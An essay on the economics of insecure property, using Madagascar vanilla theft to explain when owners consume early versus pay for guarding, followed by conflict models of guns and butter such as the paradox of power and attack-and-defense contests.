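# Guarding Insecure Property Instead of Consuming It

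## What can an owner do with property that others may take?

Property is insecure when others may take it because nobody enforces the owner's claim perfectly and without cost. The owner has to decide how much to use now, how much to save, and how much to spend on guarding what is saved. Farmers face this decision when there are thieves nearby, firms when officials are corrupt, and states when a neighbor arms itself. The same reasoning applies to any agent, human or artificial, that will need resources later and may lose them before then. Economists have modeled this decision since the 1950s, though the work was long on the margins of economics.

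Vanilla growers in north-eastern Madagascar faced a severe threat of theft in the late 2010s. A vanilla pod needs about nine months on the vine, and a pod picked too early contains less vanillin, the compound that gives the spice its aroma. The price of Madagascan vanilla rose from $100 to a record $635 a kilogram within two years (Rabary, 2018, *Vanilla villainy eats away at Madagascar's sweet reputation*, Reuters), and thieves began to strip the vines at night. Jao Nasaina, a 58-year-old grower, lost his entire crop in 2017. The next year he lived in a forest clearing beside his vines, with a spear and a home-made pistol.

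### The owner's options

Nasaina could have picked his pods before they were ripe. Picking early is a grower's way of consuming now, since he accepts a smaller payoff today instead of a larger one he may never see. Enough growers did this in 2017 that the vanillin content of Madagascan beans fell from the usual 1.8 percent to 1 percent, according to a trade ministry official whom Rabary interviewed, and some foreign buyers sent their shipments back. Rabary calls the early harvest disastrous, and it may have been for the region's reputation, but it is less clear that it was a mistake for the individual grower. Two years later, Rabary and Holland (2019) found in *Madagascar vanilla crop quality suffers as thieves spark violence* that demand was so strong that the drop in quality had hardly affected the price, although large buyers had begun to avoid the open market.

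A grower can also leave the crop on the vine unguarded, which costs nothing unless thieves take it. The BBC's *Fighting the vanilla thieves of Madagascar* describes a couple whose pods disappeared while the husband was working in his rice field nearby; they could not pay for their children's schooling that year. Leaving property unguarded is still sensible where thieves are rare, or where guarding would cost more than the owner stands to lose.

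An owner can also guard the property, which lowers the chance or size of a loss but seldom eliminates it. Berlin Ranary, whom Rabary and Holland interviewed, bought a double-barreled shotgun and patrolled his vines with other growers from February to July, resting between shifts in flimsy huts. He gave up sleep and time as well as money, and thieves still took almost 20 of his 200 kilograms.

Some owners change the property itself so that it is harder for a thief to reach or sell. Malagasy growers prick their names or serial numbers into the skin of living vanilla pods, and the marks stay legible after drying. Dealers vacuum-pack the beans, which then keep for months and can be locked indoors instead of hanging in a forest. Other owners avoid assets that tempt thieves. *The fruits (and vegetables) of crime* (Dyer 2023) surveyed 104 small farmers in Kenya about crops they wanted to grow, or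 grow more of, but did not because of theft. They most often named tomatoes, melons, kale, cabbage and spinach, which thieves can pick quickly over a long season and eat or sell at once. Avoiding these crops reduces the farmers' income even in years when nothing is stolen.

The last option is to weaken the people who might take the property. Police and vigilante groups in the vanilla region caught more than a thousand suspected thieves in about a year, by the local police chief's count, and most went to jail. Villagers beat some suspects to death. Such action leaves the crop as exposed as before but reduces the number of people able or willing to steal it. It also gives thieves a reason to come better prepared. A member of one patrol told Rabary that the patrol was armed because the robbers were.

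### Guns, butter and guard labor

Economists use *guns* to mean all resources people spend on taking or defending property, whether or not a weapon is involved, and *butter* to mean the resources they spend on producing goods for consumption. Ranary's work pollinating his flowers by hand counts as butter. His nights on patrol count as guns, and so does a lawyer's fee in a dispute over who owns the field.

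*Guard labor* is the part of this effort that consists of work. The economists Arjun Jayadev and Samuel Bowles introduced the term in the mid-2000s for work that protects property or enforces discipline instead of producing goods. They counted soldiers, private guards, prison officers and managers who supervise other workers. Development economists use the term more narrowly. *Property Rights and Economic Development* (Besley and Ghatak, 2010) uses it for the time a farmer spends protecting what is his. The difference matters when comparing figures, because Jayadev and Bowles count factory foremen, who have no counterpart in the farmer example.

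A *fortification* makes one's own property harder to take but cannot be used to take anyone else's. The iron bars and padlocks on an exporter's warehouse in the town of Maroantsetra are fortifications, but Ranary's shotgun is not, since he could use it to rob a neighbor. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) built this distinction into a model of an entire economy to ask whether every claim to property can be fully secure while nobody spends anything on offensive weapons.

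*Defensive power* is a broader term than fortification or guard labor. It means any capacity that lowers the owner's own risk of loss, including influence over other people. Gonzalez, in *The use of coercion in society*, collects examples from countries with weak courts, where businesses establish political connections, join trade associations that can stand up to officials, or turn to private protection organizations. A mafia may enforce a merchant's contracts and later threaten the merchant's property. Unlike a wall, power over people can usually also be used to take property.

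### Fixed and reducible risk

*Expropriation risk* is the probability that a thief, a rival or an authority will take an owner's holding in a given period. An owner cannot change a *fixed risk* but can lower a *reducible risk* by spending on protection.

An invented example shows how much the option to guard property can matter. Suppose a crop would fetch 60 today and will be worth 100 when ripe, but there is a one-half chance that thieves will take all of it before the harvest. If the farmer can do nothing about the thieves, waiting is worth 50 on average, so he should pick today. Now suppose he can hire a watchman who charges 10 and cuts the chance of theft to one fifth. Waiting is then worth 70 after the watchman's fee, so the farmer should hire him and wait. The crop, the initial threat and the farmer's patience are the same in both cases, and only the chance to buy a lower risk has changed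 his decision. If the watchman charged 25, waiting would be worth 55, and the farmer should again pick today.

Besley and Ghatak take the same step in their model. At first, their farmer cannot change the probability of expropriation, τ. They then let him divert some of his labor to guarding, so that the probability becomes τ(1 − γ√e₂), where e₂ is the labor he spends on guarding and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well guarding works. If γ is zero, the risk stays at τ. Because of the square root, the first hours of guarding reduce the risk the most.

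Whether a risk is reducible depends on who is trying to reduce it and what means they have. Several Malagasy communities asked for armed police but did not get them, and the head of the regional gendarmerie told Rabary and Holland that people caught selling vanilla before the season paid off the gendarmes and went free. No single grower can change that, but a village that organizes patrols can still make its own vines safer. A risk that is close to fixed for one household may therefore be reducible for fifty households together. Dyer found a similar problem in Kenya, where hiring a watchman was not worth the cost to an individual farmer even though guarded farms benefited others in the village.

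The value of the property matters too. Few growers would buy a shotgun to protect vanilla at $20 a kilogram, its price some five years before the boom. At $600 the gun is worth having, but the higher price also attracts thieves. One farmer whose plot was raided twice, despite the serial numbers on his pods, told the BBC that he would rather have the low prices back. An owner's risk depends partly on the decisions of thieves, who can respond to the owner's precautions, and a model that treats theft as a natural hazard like hail leaves those decisions out.

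### Why economists left the choice out

Most of economic theory leaves out Nasaina's problem. Besley and Ghatak note that the core results on the benefits of competitive markets assume that property rights are well defined and costlessly enforced. If enforcement is perfect, expropriation risk is zero and the farmer gains nothing from a night in the forest. If enforcement is also costless, nobody gives up any consumption to provide it, including the taxpayers who would otherwise pay for police and courts. The owner then chooses only between consuming and investing.

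Hardly anyone would defend this assumption as a description of the world. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, complain that economists rarely state it or even notice that they are making it. It also fits poorly with the other main assumption in economics, that people pursue their own interest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, observe that a person who cared only about material gain would use force whenever it was profitable.

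This simplification may do no harm if enforcement is cheap, but whether it is cheap is an empirical question. Skaperdas and Vaidya hold that the costs of conflict far exceed the usual estimates of what an economy loses through the distorting effects of taxes and trade barriers. They mean conflict in general, not only what owners spend on guarding, so the comparison alone does not show how much protection costs.

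In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer grants that economists studied crime, lawsuits and strikes, but complains that they treated each as a separate specialty and never connected them through a common theory of struggle. He points out that the words "crime," "war" and "politics" are missing from the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, long the standard text.

The idea is old. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action into war and contract, according to whether the other people affected consent. Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating what others have produced. Trygve Haavelmo was probably the first to model the idea, in 1954, with an economy in which people choose between production and appropriation. He thought appropriation was important for understanding economic development,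 but his colleagues took up his much better-known work in econometrics and not this model.

Two isolated papers followed. In 1974, Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer analyzed what happens when everyone can steal from everyone else. In 1982, Göran Skogh and Charles Stuart published a model that Hirshleifer believes was the first to include both attack and defense. The revival came at the end of the 1980s. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who contributed early models themselves, credit it largely to Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

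The phrase "guns and butter" in this literature comes from a diagram taught in many introductory economics courses, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The textbook diagram is a curve showing the combinations of military and civilian goods a country could produce with its resources. A government picks a point on the curve, and more of one good means less of the other. The diagram includes only one decision-maker and nobody who might take the butter, so it cannot explain why the government wants guns or how many would be enough.

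In the conflict models, two or more parties each decide how to divide their resources. Garfinkel and Skaperdas put both parties' butter into a common pool and award it by a *contest success function*, a formula that converts each side's guns into its chance of winning the pool or its share of it. Making a gun leaves less butter in the pool, as in the textbook, but also raises its owner's claim on that butter. A party that makes only butter ends up with nothing if its opponent has any guns. Gonzalez has each person split the day among producing, protecting and preying on others, so that protection and predation can respond to different incentives.

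### Two opposed predictions

There are two plausible accounts of what insecurity does to an owner, and they point in different directions.

On one account, insecurity makes owners give less weight to the future. A one-in-ten chance of losing next year's harvest cuts its expected value by a tenth, which has the same effect on the owner's plans as greater impatience. People who expect to lose what they hold will use it up, plant less and put off improvements. Besley and Ghatak's basic model, which takes the risk τ as given, is of this type. As τ rises, the farmer works and produces less, just as he would under a higher tax.

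The other account, which Gonzalez argues for, is that owners who expect others to take their property shift effort from producing to defending what they have. Such an owner still cares about the future, as Ranary did in giving up five months of sleep for a harvest in July.

Both accounts imply that insecure owners produce less, so the familiar finding that investment is low where property rights are weak doesn't show which is right. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at whether owners consume the resources they withhold from production or spend them on guards, walls and influence.

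Even the amount of guarding can be a misleading measure of how secure property is. When Besley and Ghatak allow their farmer to guard, and he has hours to spare, his guard labor rises with the risk τ up to a point and then falls, because he produces so little at high risk that there is not much left to protect. A district with no guards may therefore be very safe, or so insecure that people produce little worth guarding.

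Some vanilla growers picked early and others patrolled, though they lived in the same region and faced the same threat. The press reports don't count how many did each, so the case doesn't settle whether owners tend to guard insecure property or harvest it early. One response can also follow the other in a single season. Rabary and Holland describe weary farmers who feared thieves and harvested weeks or months before the agreed date.

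## When does a threat of loss lead to spending sooner, and when to paying for protection?

Picking a crop early and hiring armed patrols can both be sensible responses to the same threat of theft. It is easiest to see which is better for a single owner facing a threat of a given size. Suppose for now that thieves do not bring more men when she hires a watchman.

### A fixed risk works like impatience

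Economists describe patience with a *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. Someone with a yearly δ of 0.95 is indifferent between 95 units today and 100 next year.

Now suppose that property survives until next year with probability q, and that the owner can do nothing to change q. A payoff of 100 next year is then worth δq × 100 to her today. Only the product δq affects her plans, so if her δ is 0.95 and her property has a 60 percent chance of surviving, she will plan exactly as if her property were safe and her δ were 0.57. The effect compounds when the risk recurs every year. An owner with secure property multiplies a payoff three years away by 0.86, while the insecure owner multiplies it by 0.19.

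An early statement of this idea concerned people rather than property. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) studied a consumer who does not know how long he will live. Aase (2012) counts him among the first to bring an uncertain lifetime into the theory of the consumer. In the model, as Milevsky (2011) sets it out in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, the consumer adds up the satisfaction he expects from each future moment, weighting it by a factor for impatience and by the probability that he will still be alive. The risk of death therefore reduces the weight on future satisfaction, as impatience does.

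The extra impatience can change over time. Milevsky's example uses the Gompertz law, a standard formula in which the risk of death grows exponentially with age. His 65-year-old faces a yearly risk of about 0.8 percent, and on the same curve the risk at 85 is nearly 7 percent. The risk of losing property can also rise. A vanilla pod attracts more thieves as it ripens, so a grower may have much more reason to hurry in June than in February.

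Ngo Van Long applied the idea to property in 1975, modeling a resource owner who fears nationalization at an unknown date. He found that the owner extracts the resource too fast. In van der Ploeg's *Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches* (2017), an oil owner faces a constant yearly hazard h that a new government will start taking a share of the revenue, so the chance of this not happening within t years is e^(−ht). A secure owner pumps a fraction εr of the remaining oil each year, where r is the market interest rate and ε is a number above 1 that measures how strongly buyers respond to the oil price. If the new government would take everything, the hazard is added to the interest rate, and the same equations give a fraction ε(r + h).

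With an interest rate of 5 percent and an ε of 2, a secure owner pumps 10 percent of the remaining oil each year. An owner who also faces a 5 percent hazard of confiscation, which means losing the field after 20 years on average, pumps 20 percent. She also spends less on exploration, because she expects to keep less of whatever she finds, so more oil stays undiscovered.

Unlike an impatient owner, a threatened owner stops hurrying once the threat is gone. In van der Ploeg's model, after the government has imposed its tax and the uncertainty is over, the owner slows to the extraction pace of a secure owner, though with less oil left in the ground.

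Pumping oil faster also doesn't have to mean consuming more, because the owner can sell the oil and put the money abroad. *Resource Extraction and the Threat of Possible Expropriation* (Konrad et al., 1994) shows that Long's result depends critically on the owner having a relatively safer place to invest, such as a Swiss bank account. If the government could seize the account as easily as the oil field, the owner would still consume more and save less, but, as van der Ploeg summarizes the point, she would have no reason to pump faster. Much of what looks like a rush to spend may therefore be a move into safer assets, which is closer to protection than to consumption.

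### Paying to lower the risk

So far the owner has been unable to change q. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) introduced terms for two ways she can protect her property, and *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) still uses them. *Self-protection* is spending that makes a loss less likely, and *self-insurance* is spending that makes a loss smaller. A watchman who scares off burglars provides self-protection. A safe that burglars discover only once they are inside provides self-insurance, since it limits what they can carry away.

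Suppose an owner has 100 units of some good, and whatever she keeps grows by 30 percent by next year if nobody takes it. She can consume everything now, keep it unguarded with a 60 percent chance that it survives, or pay 10 units for a guard who raises that chance to 95 percent.

| Choice | Patient owner (δ = 0.95) | Less patient owner (δ = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Consume now | 100 | 100 |
| Hold unguarded | 74.1 | 66.3 |
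| Pay 10 and hold under guard | 105.6 | 94.5 |
| Hold, if there were no threat | 123.5 | 110.5 |

To get the guarded figure for the patient owner, take the 90 units, which grow to 117, and multiply by 0.95 for the chance of survival and again by 0.95 for the wait. She should pay the guard, but if no guard were available, she should consume everything at once. The less patient owner should consume now even though the same guard is available at the same price.

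As the bottom row shows, the less patient owner would have saved with secure property, because 110.5 is more than 100. She consumes early because her property is insecure and the guard is not quite good enough to make saving worthwhile. An observer who saw only her behavior could easily mistake her for a spendthrift.

In general, guarding beats immediate consumption when

δ × q′ × g × (W − c) > W,

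where W is the stock, c the cost of the guard, q′ the chance of survival under guard and g the growth factor. It must also beat holding the stock unguarded. That second test matters when the original threat is mild. If the property already had an 86 percent chance of surviving, the patient owner would do slightly better to save the fee and take her chances.

The size of the stock also matters if the guard charges a flat fee. With the other numbers unchanged, the patient owner should hire him only if she has more than about 68 units. Below that, the fee takes too large a share of the stock, and she should consume it instead. Two neighbors with the same tastes and the same risk of theft can therefore behave differently because one is poorer.

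These examples force an all-or-nothing choice because every unit consumed counts equally. Real people usually value a tenth meal less than a first. Suppose consuming x units in one period is worth √x, and let the patient owner divide her stock as she likes. Without a guard, she consumes about 70 units now and leaves 30 at risk. With the guard, she both spends and protects: she pays 10, consumes about 44 now and keeps 46 under protection. Her present consumption is then close to the 46 she would choose if there were no threat.

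In *The Self-Protection Problem*, Peter (2025) separates the decision whether to protect from the decision how much to protect, and points to saving as a substitute for protection. Saving instead of protecting makes sense where savings are safe, because an owner with a reserve that thieves cannot reach has less to fear from them.

*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell 1991) shows how much a household should spend on protection if it wants to minimize the sum of its expected losses and its spending on precautions. It should keep adding locks and alarms until the last dollar spent prevents just one dollar of expected theft. Precautions that thieves can see, such as iron bars on the windows, have an additional benefit because a thief may choose another house, so households in Shavell's model spend more on precautions when thieves can see them than when they cannot.

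Hidden precautions have the opposite problem. One household's safe has no noticeable effect on how many burglars work in the town. If every household bought one, burglary would pay less and burglars would put less effort into it. Households deciding alone ignore that benefit, so they buy fewer safes than they would if they could agree on a common level.

### How guarding and producing interact

In the numerical example the 100 units already exist, but a farmer has to decide both how much to grow and how well to guard it, and each decision affects the other. Ghatak (2020), in *Property Rights and Productivity of Resource Allocation in Developing Countries*, lists the risk of expropriation and private effort spent on protection as separate channels through which weak property rights do damage. An earlier model by Ghatak and Besley combines them.

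The farmer in Besley and Ghatak's model has time ē to divide among work in the field (e₁), guarding (e₂) and leisure. Work produces a harvest worth A with probability √e₁ and nothing otherwise, so his expected harvest is A√e₁. As before, thieves take the harvest with probability τ(1 − γ√e₂), where τ is the unguarded threat and γ is the effectiveness of guarding. He works before he knows whether they will come. Leisure can't be stolen, and an hour of it is worth as much to him as a unit of consumption.

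This model has no waiting, so it has no δ. Leisure has the same role here as immediate consumption did for the owner of the 100 units. It is the safe payoff, and the farmer turns to it when the insecure one looks poor.

He chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximize

[1 − τ(1 − γ√e₂)] × A√e₁ + ē − e₁ − e₂.

The term in square brackets is the chance that he keeps his harvest. If he has time to spare, he should work until the last hour in the field is worth exactly the hour of leisure he gives up for it, and the same goes for his last hour on guard. This gives two conditions:

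[1 − τ + τγ√e₂] × A / (2√e₁) = 1

τγ × A√e₁ / (2√e₂) = 1

The second condition rearranges to √e₂ = (τγA/2) × √e₁, which ties guarding to production. The more he grows, the more there is to guard. Substituting this into the first condition gives

√e₁ = [A(1 − τ)/2] × 1 / [1 − (τγA/2)²].

The first factor is what he would choose if he could not guard at all. The second factor is never less than 1, so the chance to guard makes him produce more. This happens because each activity raises the value of the other. A better-guarded field is worth working harder, a fuller field is worth guarding better, and the second factor adds up all the rounds of that feedback. Multiplying by τγA/2 then gives the solution for guard labor:

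√e₂ = τγ(1 − τ)A² / [4 − (τγA)²].

Taking A = 1.6 and γ = 1, the solution at five levels of threat is as follows.

| Threat τ | Field labor if guarding is impossible | Field labor with guarding | Guard labor | Guard labor ÷ field labor | Remaining risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.410 | 0.431 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.625 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
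| 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Guard labor peaks at a threat of 0.625. In the equation that ties guarding to production, the multiplier τγA/2 grows with the threat while √e₁ shrinks. As the threat rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the multiplier becomes two and a half times as large and √e₁ falls by little more than a quarter, so guarding increases. From 0.8 to 0.95, the multiplier grows by only about a fifth and √e₁ falls by about two thirds, so guarding decreases.

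At τ = 1, when theft is certain unless he guards, he neither farms nor guards. Guarding alone would protect nothing because he has grown nothing, and if he only farmed, his crop would be stolen. With these numbers, starting both at once isn't worthwhile either.

The ratio of guard labor to field labor, by contrast, equals (τγA/2)², so it keeps rising with the threat, τ. A bigger threat makes the harvest worth less, which discourages both kinds of work, but it also means that each hour of guarding prevents more theft. A guard who cuts the risk of theft by a tenth lowers a 20 percent risk by two percentage points and an 80 percent risk by eight.

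This second fact depends on Besley and Ghatak's assumption that guarding removes a given *share* of the threat. If an hour of guarding instead removed a given number of percentage points, the ratio would stay constant as the threat grew, so long as some risk remained. Neither version is obviously right. A fence may stop a fixed share of casual thieves but do nothing about an organized gang. The feedback between guarding and producing does not depend on this choice, and I expect it to hold in most reasonable versions of the model.

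### A busy farmer and a homeowner

The results change when the farmer has no idle time, because each hour of guarding then takes an hour away from field work. Besley and Ghatak show that in this case guard labor always rises with the threat and field labor always falls. Better guarding methods (a higher γ) also draw hours away from the field, whereas they increase production when the farmer has spare time.

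The clearest case is a farmer who puts no value on leisure and so always uses all his time. With γ = 1 and one unit of time, he spends 5 percent of it on guarding at a threat of 0.2, 25 percent at 0.5 and 42 percent at 0.8. The share approaches half as theft becomes certain, and he never gives up because he gains nothing from leisure.

A farmer who does value leisure may not stay fully occupied as the threat grows. Suppose A = 1.6 again, but he has only 0.2 units of time. At low levels of threat, he would like to work more hours than he has, and his guard labor rises with τ. Once τ passes 0.625, he takes some leisure, and his guard labor falls as it did in the table. The claim that guard labor always rises therefore holds only while he is fully occupied.

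Whether a farmer is short of time depends partly on whether he can hire help at the going wage. But Besley and Ghatak point out that an owner who hires guards has to prevent them from taking the property themselves. That may be why so many owners in poor regions guard their own crops, though the model does not establish it.

The other variant concerns property that plays no part in production, such as a home, which is there whether or not its owner goes to work. If losing it would cost her L and she has time to spare, her guard labor is (τγL/2)². It keeps rising with the threat τ, because the threat does not reduce what she has to lose. With L and γ both equal to 1, it goes from 0.01 at a threat of 0.2 to 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.23 at 0.95. Her paid work does not change unless she runs out of time, and then each extra hour of guarding is an hour less of paid work.

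Besley and Ghatak add that if a person enjoys other consumption less without a home, a greater threat to the home also makes earning less worthwhile, at least when the threat is small to begin with. A competitive insurance market would remove this effect. They are rightly cautious about general conclusions, because the predictions change with the case.

Still, the contrast between the farm and the home is useful. Guard labor collapses under a severe threat when the owner can respond by not creating the property. An owner who already holds something valuable can only consume it, move it, guard it or leave it unprotected, so the worked example describes her better than the farm model does.

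### What favors guarding

Protection has to work well enough to justify its price. The patient owner of 100 units should pay up to about 14.8 units for a guard who raises the chance of survival to 95 percent. If he charges 10, he must raise it to at least 90 percent, or she should consume instead. A guard who achieves 95 percent exceeds that minimum by only five percentage points, and thieves could eliminate this margin by arming themselves in response.

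Patience matters for a similar reason, since the owner pays for protection now and benefits later. In the example, protection is worth buying only if δ is at least 0.90. When the risk is fixed, a low q and a low δ have the same effect, so nobody could tell from the owner's plans which one was low. The comparison between risk and impatience fails when she can reduce the risk, because a low q may then be a reason to hire a guard, while a low δ is always a reason not to.

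The case for guarding an asset is much stronger when the asset is durable. Raising the yearly chance of survival from 60 to 95 percent makes a single payment next year worth 58 percent more. If the asset is an orchard that pays the same amount every year until somebody seizes it, the same improvement makes the stream of payments about seven times as valuable to an owner with a δ of 0.95, because losing the orchard in any year also means losing every later harvest. She should pay a guard at most a third of a harvest to protect one year's harvest alone, but up to 77 percent of a harvest every year to keep the orchard.

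A productive asset is also more worth guarding. In the one-year example, the stock has to grow by at least 23 percent to justify the fee, so a store of grain that only keeps its weight would not be worth protecting. In the farm model, cutting A from 1.6 to 1.2 at a threat of 0.5 reduces guard labor by almost three quarters. The farmer guards less because he has less to lose, and partly because he grows less on poorer land.

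Finally, the choice depends heavily on what the owner would get by consuming the property at once. The example assumed that she could enjoy all 100 units today, but many assets lose value when they are used up or sold in a hurry. A half-built house is hard to live in, and a dairy cow yields beef only once. The less patient owner, who preferred 100 units today to a guarded stock worth 94.5, should hire the guard if a hasty sale would bring in less than 94.5. If the sale would bring in only 60, even leaving the stock unguarded would be better than selling, since the unguarded stock is worth 66.3 to her, and guarding it would be better still.

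A vanilla grower is in much the same position. In years when buyers paid almost as much for unripe pods as for ripe ones, he had much less reason to guard his crop until July.

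## How much do owners spend on arms when each can take from the other?

The watchman who charged 10 units was worth hiring because the thieves never reacted to him. When thieves can respond and owners can also use their guns to take from others, how much an owner should spend on arms depends on how much everyone else spends. Economists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

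### Two owners and one pool

Garfinkel and Skaperdas start with two identical owners. Each has R units of a secure resource, a mix of labor and land, and divides it between guns, G, and butter, R − G. Both owners' butter goes into the common pool, and owner 1 wins the whole pool with probability

p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m).

In the ratio form of the contest success function, the exponent m is conflict effectiveness, and a low m means luck matters more. An owner with twice as many guns as her rival wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1 and 80 percent if m is 2. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for medieval feudal levies.

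The model doesn't require the owners to fight. If they are neutral toward risk, so that a 50% chance of getting 100 units is worth 50 units to them, p₁ can also be the share that owner 1 gets when the two divide the pool peacefully according to their strength.

Owner 1 chooses her guns to maximize p₁ × (R − G₁ + R − G₂). One more gun raises her chance of winning by m × p₁p₂/G₁, and she gains that fraction of the whole pool. The gun also costs a unit of butter. She would have eaten that unit only if she had won, so its expected cost to her is p₁ and not 1. She should stop adding guns when

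(m × p₁p₂/G₁) × total butter = p₁.

Because the owners are identical, each wins half the time and total butter is 2(R − G). The condition then reduces to G = m(R − G), which gives

G = mR/(m + 1), and an expected payoff of R/(m + 1).

If R is 100 and m is 1, each owner spends 50 on guns and expects to consume 50. If m is 0.5, each spends 33.3 and expects to consume 66.7. Without guns, each would consume 100. Since both owners spend the same amount on guns, each still has an even chance of winning.

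Both owners would gain from disarming, but neither can count on the other to do it. Suppose m is 1 and they agree to hold only 10 guns each, which leaves each with 90 units of butter. An owner who quietly raised her stock to 30 would have a three-in-four chance of winning a pool of 160, for an expected 120 units. Once both have 50 guns, each expects 50 units and neither can gain by changing her stock alone. Her expected butter would fall to 49.1 if she went up to 60 guns and to 48.9 if she went down to 40.

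Each owner spends more on guns when there are more rivals. If n owners put their butter into one pool, the same calculation gives G = m(n − 1)R / [1 + m(n − 1)]. With m equal to 1, three owners each spend two thirds of their resources on guns, and ten owners each spend 90 percent.

The cost term, p₁, affects the choice between consuming and guarding. An owner who would probably lose the butter anyway gives up little by buying a gun instead, so insecurity itself lowers the cost of arming. But owners in this model live for one period and cannot consume their resources before the contest. The model therefore explains how much they arm, not whether they would have preferred to consume early.

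### Why a poorer owner may do as well as a richer one

Suppose one owner has 140 units, the other has 60, and m is 1. In equilibrium each buys 50 guns. The richer owner produces 90 units of butter and the poorer one 10, yet each expects to end up with 50. Hirshleifer named this result the *paradox of power*.

Both owners have the same number of guns, which follows from the condition for the last gun. Dividing both sides by p₁ gives G₁ = m × p₂ × total butter for the richer owner, and the poorer owner's condition is G₂ = m × p₁ × total butter. If either owner had more guns, her p would be larger than the other's, and the two conditions would then require her to have fewer guns, a contradiction. Each owner's wealth drops out because butter goes into the same pool whoever makes it. The same number of guns takes 83 percent of the poorer owner's resources and 36 percent of the richer owner's.

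With secure property, the richer owner would have consumed 140 units and the poorer one 60. Insecurity reduces the richer owner's consumption by 90 units and the poorer one's by only 10, so the richer owner has a much stronger reason to want courts and police.

The result fails when the gap in wealth is too wide. With m equal to 1, the poorer owner must have more than a third of what the richer one has, or she runs out of resources before she can match her rival's guns. If the holdings are 160 and 40, the poorer owner turns everything into guns and the richer one buys about 49. The poorer owner then expects 49 units of butter, more than the 40 she would have if property were secure, and the richer one expects 61. The gap narrows but doesn't close, which Hirshleifer called the weak form of the paradox.

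The exact 50-50 equality also fails under less special assumptions about preferences and production. Skaperdas notes that when owners dislike risk, or when they produce different goods that are more useful together, the richer side generally has more power. A poorer owner's tendency to put a larger share of her resources into arms has a simpler basis, since she gives up little by producing less.

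### Why the less productive side arms more

Now let the owners differ in skill. Owner 1 turns each unit of her resource into β₁ units of butter, and owner 2 turns hers into β₂, but both make guns equally well. A gun costs the more productive owner more butter, so she buys fewer. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the ratio

G₂/G₁ = (β₁/β₂)^(1/(m + 1)).

Suppose each owner has 100 units, m is 1, and owner 1 is four times as productive. Owner 2 then makes 83 guns against owner 1's 42 and wins two times out of three. Owner 1 produces 233 of the 250 units of butter but expects to consume 83, while owner 2 produces 17 and expects to consume 167. If property were secure, owner 1 would consume 400 and owner 2 would consume 100.

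Skaperdas finds historical parallels in the Central Asian peoples who repeatedly conquered richer settled states, from the Roman empires to China. The medieval Arab historian Ibn Khaldun based a theory of history on such conquests, arguing that the conquerors grow soft and fall to the next invaders from the steppe. Skaperdas warns against taking the inverse relation literally, because productive countries are sometimes also powerful. One reason is that skill at making butter often carries over to making guns. If owner 1 were four times as good at both, she would give up no more butter to make a gun than owner 2 does, and her disadvantage would disappear.

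### Separating defense from attack

A gun in these models both protects its owner's butter and takes the other side's. Gonzalez's division of the day into production, protection and predation separates the two uses. He assumes many identical people and adds a number, θ, for how effective an hour of protection is compared with an hour of predation. In equilibrium each person keeps a share θ/(θ + 1) of what he produces and spends the same fraction of his time on protection as on predation:

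m / (θ + 1 + 2m).

If θ and m are both 1, people spend a quarter of their time guarding, a quarter stealing and half producing, so they lose as much production as in the two-owner pool. If protection is four times as effective as predation, they spend a seventh of their time guarding and a seventh stealing, and they keep 80 percent of what they make.

In a variant, Gonzalez makes predation a full-time occupation. People then become predators until stealing yields no more than working. With m equal to 1, 62 percent become predators when θ is 1, and 24 percent when θ is 4. Property is never fully secure in either version, because each person faces too many potential thieves to deter them all.

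In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025) separate the roles more sharply. A defender and an attacker each divide a fixed endowment between guns and butter, and m is 1. The attacker always keeps his own butter, and he takes the defender's only if he wins.

Suppose the defender and the attacker each have 100 units, and each gun takes one unit to make. The defender makes 27.6 guns and the attacker makes 17.1. The defender keeps his butter 62 percent of the time and expects to consume 44.7 units.

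The defender arms more because he gives up less expected consumption for each gun. He had a 38 percent chance of losing the butter he gives up anyway, while nobody threatens the attacker's butter. Earlier research had explained heavy spending by defenders through *loss aversion*, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain, or through networks in which the defender must hold every point. Chowdhury and Topolyan show that neither is needed to explain it.

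Solving their first-order conditions directly, as in the example above, shows that the defender makes more guns than the attacker whenever his cost per gun is less than twice the attacker's. They claim a weaker result, that he does so only if his cost is below three quarters of the attacker's, but the formula they print for the attacker's guns does not satisfy those conditions.

A poor attacker may spend everything on guns and produce nothing. If he has 10 units and the defender has 80, he spends all 10 on guns and the defender spends 20, leaving a pool of 60. The attacker wins the pool one time in three, so he expects 20, twice what he could have produced. This fits bandits, and Chowdhury and Topolyan also apply it to cybercriminal groups that live entirely off their attacks.

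Their use of the model to explain the war in Ukraine is less convincing. They point out that Ukraine spent 34 percent of its national income on its military in 2024, while Russia spent 7.1 percent. But the model's result concerns the number of guns, not the share of income, and in dollars Russia spent more, $149 billion to Ukraine's $64.7 billion. A smaller economy devoting a larger share to arms fits the paradox of power at least as well.

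### Can walls stop all attacks?

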